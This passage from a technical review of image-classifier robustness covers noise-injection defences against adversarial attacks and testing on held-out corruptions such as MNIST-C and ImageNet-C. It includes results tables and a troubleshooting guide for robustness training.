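*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) describes one of those defences. It adds noise with a learned covariance just before the final layer and trains on clean images alone. To keep the noise from shrinking, the training objective favours a large wᵀΣw, the same score variance that raises the flip rate in the earlier formula. With margin m and score noise s, the error rate is Φ(−m/s), whose slope is never steeper than 1/(s√(2π)). An attack that lowers the margin by δ can therefore raise the error rate by at most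 δ/(s√(2π)), which shrinks as the noise grows.

But stronger noise also causes more errors without an attack. If m = 1 and the attack removes the whole margin, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 50% at s = 0.5, and from 31% to 50% at s = 2. The attack adds fewer errors in the second case only because the classifier was already worse, so a small gap between clean and attacked accuracy does not by itself show that a network is robust. Training can offset the extra errors from noise by enlarging the margins.

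In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, the same group (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) later developed a stronger attack that averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image. Their own defence had a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 58.6% under a standard 100-step attack, but only 37.6% under the new one. The accuracy of *Parametric Noise Injection* fell from 31.4% to 13.7%. They did not test the method of Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, so its small advantage over independent noise still needs confirmation under this kind of attack.

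### Noise fitted to a particular image change

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured the covariance instead of learning it. Their main experiments used Fashion-MNIST and a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network on clean images.
2. Feed it clean and modified versions of the training images, and record how the modification changes the activations of one layer, usually the second convolutional layer.
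3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes and scale it to a chosen average variance per neuron.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer, add noise with this covariance to the layer's activations, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The noise is strongest in the directions in which the modification moves the activations. Training then makes the later layers less sensitive to those directions, as it does with the penalty weighted by Σ.

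Preble and colleagues tested four adversarial attacks and ten other modifications. They compared noise with the full covariance to two kinds of independent noise, one that kept each neuron's variance and one with equal variance for all neurons. Comparing with the first kind isolates the effect of correlation because the variances match. The noise variance was 2.0 for attacks and 0.5 for other modifications. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over ten runs. AutoPGD uses the network's gradients, while the Square attack does not.

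| Change to test images | Correlated noise | Independent, own variances | Independent, equal variances | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack, strength 0.16 | 33 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Square attack, strength 0.16 | 75 | 71 | 59 | 6 |
| Black square over part of image | 78 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Brightness | 84 | 61 | 44 | 57 |
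| Contrast | 49 | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 82 | 70 | 62 | 59 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

Correlation mattered most for natural modifications such as blur, rotation and covered areas, where independent noise gave almost no protection. Independent noise gave some protection against attacks, and it accounted for most of the protection against the Square attack. Elastic distortion was the only modification that no noise helped against.

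Adding correlated noise to the hidden layer during training even improved accuracy under independent pixel noise, from 70% to 82%. This fits the earlier calculation showing that independent pixel errors become correlated when neurons with overlapping weights sum them.

The team also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, testing only adversarial attacks, with four runs per setting. At the best noise strength, the full covariance again significantly improved accuracy under attack.

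### Protection that carries over and protection that does not

In those tests, the noise came from the same kind of modification the network later faced. When Preble and colleagues used a different kind, the protection against natural modifications mostly disappeared. Noise fitted to rotation, for example, did little against motion blur. The main exceptions were closely related modifications. Noise fitted to either Gaussian or impulse noise helped against the other, and noise fitted to snow also helped against increased brightness.

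Noise fitted to one gradient-based attack, by contrast, worked almost equally well against the others. Even noise fitted to images with Gaussian pixel noise gave similar protection. Against AutoPGD, this noise did slightly worse than noise fitted to AutoPGD itself at an attack strength of 0.04 (69% versus 72%) but better at 0.18 (33% versus 25%). Noise probably transfers between gradient-based attacks because they all exploit the same sensitive directions of the network, whereas rotation and blur move the activations in different ways.

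The method therefore helps most against natural changes when the designer knows which change to expect. But anyone who can produce the modified images for step 2 can also train on them directly. Preble and colleagues compared the two approaches only for attacks, and direct training, known as adversarial training, was more accurate. Under a gradient-based attack of strength 0.1, it reached 74% accuracy, while correlated hidden noise reached 57%.

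### Correlated noise on the pixels

The experiments on these three designs don't show that noise inside the network protects against correlated pixel noise. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues tested only adversarial attacks, and the random pixel noise in the other two sets of experiments was independent across pixels. The brightness test of Preble and colleagues comes closest to an offset shared by all pixels, but it only brightens images.

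That test also suggests the hidden noise would have to match the pixel noise. Only noise fitted to brightness or snow helped much against brightness changes, so noise fitted to independent pixel errors would probably do little against a common offset.

A direct test would fit the hidden covariance to recordings of the correlated pixel noise. Let A be the matrix of gradients of the layer's activations with respect to the pixels. Weak pixel noise with covariance Σ reaches the layer with covariance AΣAᵀ. Injecting noise with this covariance gives the later layers roughly the same training as noisy images would. However, A varies from image to image, while the method uses one covariance for all images. The covariance also leaves out any average shift, such as the shift from clipping on a black background. In addition, the frozen layers cannot learn to filter the noise. The method would therefore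 probably do no better than adding the recorded noise to the training images.

### When to try it

Hidden noise is mainly worth trying when the early layers cannot change, for instance because they are built into hardware or several classifiers share them. One can then store the clean activations once and retrain only the later layers, adding new noise in each pass. Hidden noise may also help alongside other training methods when occlusion is expected, although the evidence for this comes from small networks.

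In the experiments on Fashion-MNIST, adding noise to a convolutional layer worked better than adding it to a fully connected one. A variance of about 0.5 per neuron is a reasonable start for activations between −1 and 1, but the best value depends on the task. Raising the variance from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered accuracy from 70% to 64% under moderate motion blur, but raised it from 45% to 55% under an AutoPGD attack of strength 0.10. Stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images.

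It is worth training a second network with independent noise that has the same variance at each neuron. If that network does equally well, there is no need to estimate and store a covariance matrix.

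## Testing on corruptions not used in training

A network can learn to withstand almost any disturbance that appears in its training images. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) took a small convolutional network trained on clean digits and fine-tuned it on one corruption at a time, such as fog or a sideways shift of the digit. On test images with the same corruption, its accuracy averaged 99.1% over 15 corruptions, about the same as on clean digits. Before fine-tuning, it had classified 56% of the shifted digits correctly.

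A high score on the training noise is therefore weak evidence that a defence works against other noise. The network may have become less sensitive to noise in general, or it may have learned a trick that works only for that noise. Testing on unfamiliar noise distinguishes the two. A row-sum penalty, for instance, cancels an offset common to all pixels but not a brightness ramp. Preble and colleagues found that protection against one natural image change mostly failed against others.

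### A test plan

The plan extends the earlier matched-variance test to noise that the network has never met:

1. Before training, divide the available noises into three groups, one for training, one for choosing settings such as σ and λ, and one for the final test.
2. Hold out whole families of noise. If the network trains on smooth noise, the final group could contain independent noise, stripes, brightness ramps and a common offset, all at matched variance.
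3. Hold out correlation lengths inside and outside the training range. If ℓ is 2 to 3 or 5 to 6 pixels in training, then ℓ = 4 tests interpolation, while ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 12 test extrapolation.
4. Vary the strength from σ = 0 to about twice the highest value used in training.
5. Add real noise recordings that played no part in the noise model, and a public test set such as MNIST-C.
6. Report the clean accuracy, the accuracy on each corruption and the worst of these, for several training runs.

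The separate figures matter because average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some corruptions falls sharply. Yin and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network with independent Gaussian noise raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 82.9%. But it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 71.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% on low-contrast images.

The worst result is partly due to chance, because the lowest of many measurements tends to be too low. If the true accuracy were 90% on each of 15 corruptions, with 10,000 test images per corruption, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 89.5%. Retesting the worst corruption with fresh noise removes this small bias.

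It also helps to check whether the test set covers both coarse and fine disturbances. Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, applied a high-pass filter to the difference, and calculated what share of the squared pixel values remained. If this share is high for every corruption in a test set, the test cannot reveal a weakness to smooth noise.

### The 15 corruptions of MNIST-C

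Mu and Gilmer started from 31 corruptions and selected 15 that were difficult for networks, realistic and different from one another, and that left the digit readable to people. They applied each to the MNIST test set at a single, fixed severity. The corruptions fall into six groups:

- Shot noise and impulse noise disturb each pixel independently. Shot noise depends on brightness, and impulse noise turns random pixels black or white.
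- Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, and motion blur smears the image along a line.
- Shear, scaling, rotation and translation change the digit's shape or position.
- Brightness lightens the image, fog adds an uneven haze, and stripe inverts the pixel values in a vertical band through the centre.
- Spatter, dotted lines and zigzags cover parts of the image.
- Canny edges replaces the digit with its detected outlines.

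Thus 13 of the 15 corruptions are spatially structured, but none is random Gaussian noise with a chosen covariance matrix. Brightness is the closest to a common offset, and fog is the closest to smooth noise, but neither darkens the image as mean-zero noise can. MNIST-C can therefore reveal a weakness to coarse changes, but it cannot replace a test with correlated noise.

Pessimal noise, one of the 16 corruptions left out of the benchmark, is closer to the correlated noise discussed here. It is Gaussian noise whose covariance matrix Mu and Gilmer trained to maximise the loss of their baseline network. They then froze the matrix and repeated the noise in a 2 × 2 pattern across the image. They released code for all 31 corruptions, so others can add this noise to a test. Because they fitted the matrix to one network, the noise may not be the worst for another.

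The baseline network was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and averaged 90.7% over the 15 corruptions, so its error rate rose about twelvefold. (The published average of 91.2% includes the clean images as a sixteenth condition.) More than half of the errors came from translation and Canny edges, neither of which is noise. The average accuracy over the other 13 corruptions was 95.1%. The separate results for each corruption are therefore more useful than the overall average to anyone interested mainly in sensor noise.

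### Four defences that lowered the average

Mu and Gilmer then tested four published defences against adversarial attacks. The first two used adversarial training, one with a multi-step attack called PGD. The other had two versions, one trained with PGD and one with attacks from a generator network. The third defence was a capsule network, which organises neurons into groups meant to represent parts of an object. The fourth, ABS, has a separate generative model for each class and classifies a digit by how well each model can reproduce it.

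The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row averages the 15 corruptions without the clean images.

| Test images | Baseline | First defence, PGD | Second defence, PGD | Second defence, generator | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
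| Brightness | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Average of 15 | 90.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 |

All the defended networks did worse on average, although most did better on Canny edges. Clean accuracy and accuracy on shot noise were almost no help in predicting the failures on brightness and fog.

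Mu and Gilmer suggest a likely cause of the PGD-trained network's failures. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove small changes by treating every pixel below about 0.5 as black and every pixel above it as white. This thresholding fails when an offset pushes the background towards or past the threshold, and when impulse noise makes changes too large to remove.

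The defended networks differed from the baseline in architecture as well as training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing three robustly trained networks with ordinary networks of the same design. Robust training still lowered MNIST-C accuracy, from 86.9% to 75.6%, from 74.3% to 68.6%, and from 89.8% to 87.0%. The three ordinary networks differed by more than 15 percentage points on MNIST-C, although all were at least 98.8% accurate on clean digits. Every defence therefore needs an undefended network of the same design for comparison.

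The choice of average also matters. Mu and Gilmer report a relative corruption error, which compares how much a corruption raises the error rates of two networks. For a network f, a baseline b and a corruption c, it is

(E_c(f) − E_clean(f)) / (E_c(b) − E_clean(b)),

where E is the error rate. Averaged over the corruptions and written as a percentage, this measure is 100 for the baseline by definition and 579 for the PGD version of the second defence. More than half of the 579 comes from brightness alone. The baseline lost only 1.9 points there, so the defended network's loss of 88 points counts 46-fold. The measure is useful for finding new weaknesses, but a single corruption that the baseline handles easily can dominate it.

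### Training on all corruptions but one

Training on many corruptions might protect against new ones even if training on one does not. Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned the baseline on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, then repeated the experiment with a different corruption left out each time. They report that average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The table shows some of the individual results, with averages over the 15 benchmark corruptions, in per cent.

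| Test corruption | Trained on clean images | Trained on all other corruptions | Trained on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Brightness | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
| Average of 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 |

The small average gain comes entirely from translation. Over the other 14 corruptions, the average falls from 93.1% to 92.5%. The worst loss was on stripe, even though the training set included images with all their pixel values inverted. The network had apparently learned to handle fully inverted digits but not partly inverted ones. But on fog, training on the other corruptions worked as well as training that included fog.

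Yin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10-C and got much better results. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained on the others at the same severity and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy fell slightly on brightness but on no other corruption.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of corruptions. CIFAR-10-C contains several similar kinds of noise and blur, so a network tested on shot noise had already trained on speckle noise, and one tested on Gaussian blur had trained on defocus blur. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on each of these two held-out corruptions, but by only 0.6 points on fog, which resembles fewer of the other corruptions. The MNIST baseline also had less room to improve because it was already accurate on most noise and blur. The plan above holds out whole families of corruptions because testing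 on one that closely resembles a training corruption is a weak test.

### Tuned Gaussian noise

Rusak and colleagues found that training with independent Gaussian noise can protect against many other corruptions if the noise has the right strength. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier, adding noise to half of the images in each batch and clipping the results to the range from 0 to 1. They tried several fixed values of σ and values drawn at random from a set, and a fixed σ of about 0.5 worked best. They suggest that earlier studies found little transfer because the noise was either so strong that the network learned it as a special case or so weak that the noisy images barely differed from clean ones.

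Training with independent Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed clean accuracy. Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions, so a fairer comparison leaves out all the noise corruptions. Accuracy on the rest rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The gain came mainly from corruptions that affect fine detail, such as glass blur, where accuracy rose from 27% to 38%, and pixelation, where it rose from 45% to 55%. Training didn't help with the coarser corruptions, as accuracy fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on low contrast.

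On MNIST-C, the same training raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, which Rusak and colleagues reported as a new record. Later methods may have surpassed it. With clean images excluded from both averages, the record was only 1.7 points above Mu and Gilmer's undefended baseline. A new MNIST-C score is hard to interpret without a list of the corruptions used in training, since training on all 31 gives 97.5%.

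About half of the gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. Accuracy on brightness rose from 88% to 98%. Clipping probably explains why these results seem to conflict with those on photographs. At σ = 0.5, clipping brightens a black background by about 0.2 on average, so the noisy training digits had an uneven grey background much like that of the fog images. It brightens photographs much less. If this explanation is right, the improvement on fog does not show that independent noise protects against smooth noise in general. Testing with negative offsets, or on digits with reduced contrast, would help to check the explanation.

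Rusak and colleagues also compared values of σ by accuracy on the benchmarks themselves. The corruptions were absent from training but still influenced the choice of σ, which makes the final scores slightly optimistic. The test plan includes the second group of noises to prevent this.

### Letting a generator choose the noise

Gaussian noise need not be the most harmful noise of a given size. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, the generator, to turn random Gaussian numbers into noise that causes as many errors as possible. In adversarial noise training, the generator and the classifier train against each other:

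1. Start with a trained classifier and a generator that initially produces Gaussian noise.
2. Scale the generator's noise to a fixed norm, taking clipping into account, and add it to training images.
3. Update the generator to increase the classifier's loss.
4. Update the classifier to reduce its loss on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions.
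5. Save the generator at regular intervals for use in later batches, and regularly replace it with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier.

The earlier generators keep the classifier from forgetting how to handle previous noise. Without them, ImageNet-C accuracy was about 2 points lower. The new generators keep the search from settling on one kind of noise.

In the main version, the generator processes each pixel separately, so its noise is independent between pixels. This noise was still far more harmful than Gaussian noise. For the ordinary ResNet50, the typical norm needed to change the label was 39.0 for Gaussian noise, 39.1 for uniform noise and 15.7 for the generator's noise. Gaussian and uniform noise were almost equally harmful, which agrees with the linear theory, because a weighted sum of many independent values is approximately Gaussian whatever their distribution.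 The greater harm from the generator's noise must have another cause, perhaps the network's nonlinearity or correlations between the three colour channels of a pixel.

Adversarial noise training raised these typical norms to 136.7 for Gaussian noise and 95.4 for noise from a newly trained generator, compared with 74.8 and 31.8 after training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5.

A second version of the generator replaces one layer with filters of 3 × 3 pixels, which allows local correlation. Two pixels can then share random inputs only if they are at most two rows and two columns apart. The table compares the versions by percentage accuracy on ImageNet. "Stylised images" are photographs redrawn in random artistic styles, which encourage the network to rely on shape more than texture.

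| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 33 | 46 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 35 | 44 |
| Generator, independent | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 36 | 44 |
| Generator, locally correlated | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 39 | 44 |
| Independent and stylised images | 74.9 | 52.2 | 49.2 | 42 | 49 |
| Locally correlated and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | 48 | 55 |

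Without stylised images, local correlation added 3 points on snow, whose flakes resemble the learned noise, but slightly lowered both averages. It did not help with fog, whose patterns are much broader than three pixels.

The locally correlated version combined with stylised images gave the best overall result, but simple Gaussian noise with stylised images did almost as well, reaching 52% on the whole benchmark, 48% on snow and 57% on fog. Local correlation may therefore have contributed little even here. Rusak and colleagues also limited the correlated generator's noise to a norm of 70 and the independent generator's to 135, so the correlated noise had only about a quarter of the power. A stronger version might have performed differently.

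On MNIST-C, the classifier trained with the independent generator scored 92.4%, the same as the one trained with simpler Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues did not report an MNIST-C result for the correlated version.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If independent noise fails against fog because it has too little power at low frequencies, training on noise with fog's power spectrum should help. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They measured the typical strength of each wave pattern in the difference between foggy and clean images, then generated "fog noise" by giving each pattern a random Gaussian amplitude of matching strength and adding the patterns together.

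Training on this noise made the network less accurate on the benchmark's fog at every severity.

| Fog severity | Ordinary training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The training had the intended effect on random noise. Fourier heat maps showed the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves, but this robustness did not extend to fog.

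A power spectrum leaves out the phases of the waves, which determine where their peaks and troughs lie. For example, a single bright pixel on a black background has equal power at all frequencies, as independent noise does on average. The spectrum also leaves out the sign of a change, so it cannot show that fog lightens the image. Nor does it show how a change depends on the image. Fog changes dark areas more than light ones, which reduces contrast, but fog noise is drawn without regard to the scene.

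A covariance matrix has the same limits. A zero mean and a covariance matrix completely describe additive Gaussian noise, so the experiment does not contradict the flip-rate formula. It shows that a disturbance can have the same Σ as Gaussian noise and still affect a network differently. A covariance model worked better for Terbe and colleagues, whose hologram noise was close to Gaussian.

These omissions explain why fog noise might not help, but not why it did harm. Yin and colleagues suggest that natural images contain so much low-frequency information that a network can't easily learn to ignore it. Training on fog noise may have pushed the network to rely on finer detail, which fog weakens by lowering contrast. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

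### Changing the contrast instead of adding noise

Training on low-frequency changes can work if they more closely resemble the corruptions in the test. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a network on images with altered contrast, using 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy on fog, frost and brightness improved, and its clean error stayed at 11.8%. Its average error over all corruptions fell from 40.9% to 39.1%. That average includes contrast, which the network was trained on, so the improvements on fog, frost and brightness are better evidence of transfer. Accuracy on blur fell.

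Saikia and colleagues also trained a second network with Gaussian noise and blur to cover fine disturbances, and averaged the two networks' predictions. This pair had an average corruption error of 28.4%, slightly better than the 29.0% of two networks each trained on all three changes. Penalising differences between neighbouring activations in the second network's first layer lowered the error to 25.9%, but clean error was slightly higher, at 11.7% compared with 11.0% for the pair trained on all three changes.

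Another option is to train on a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture originally chosen to improve clean accuracy, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 86.1% on average across CIFAR-10-C, and from 90.0% to 94.6% on fog. It fell only on pixelation. AutoAugment did much better on coarse corruptions than training with either Gaussian noise or fog noise, but these tests don't measure robustness to random smooth noise.

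### What to do when a test fails

Each failure suggests a first change to try. The modified network should then be tested on noise that did not influence that choice, because noise that has guided training no longer counts as held out.

| Test failure | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy drops | Training noise is too strong or too frequent | Add clean images, reduce σ or try a larger network |
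| Accuracy is lower under weaker noise than at the training strength | The network depends on the noise | Draw σ from a range that includes zero |
| Accuracy drops at new correlation lengths | The training noise covers too few lengths | Train on a wider range of ℓ and hold out new values |
| Synthetic noise is harmless but real recordings are not | The model has the wrong Σ, or Σ does not describe the noise fully | Check the mean, the distribution and any dependence on the scene, then train on recordings |
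| A common offset is harmless but ramps or smooth noise are not | A row-sum penalty cancels only the uniform pattern | Train with smooth noise or use a penalty weighted by Σ |
| Fine noise is harmless but fog or low contrast is not | Training has made the network rely more on coarse patterns | Add contrast changes or varied transformations and check a Fourier heat map |
| Small adversarial changes are harmless but brightness is not | The network may be applying a fixed brightness threshold | Test positive and negative offsets separately and add them to training |
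| The average is good but one corruption is very harmful | Training includes nothing similar | If it can occur in use, train on related corruptions and hold out another of the same family |
| Results differ greatly between training runs | Clean training leaves important weight sums or gradients undetermined | Compare more runs and add the expected noise or a suitable penalty |
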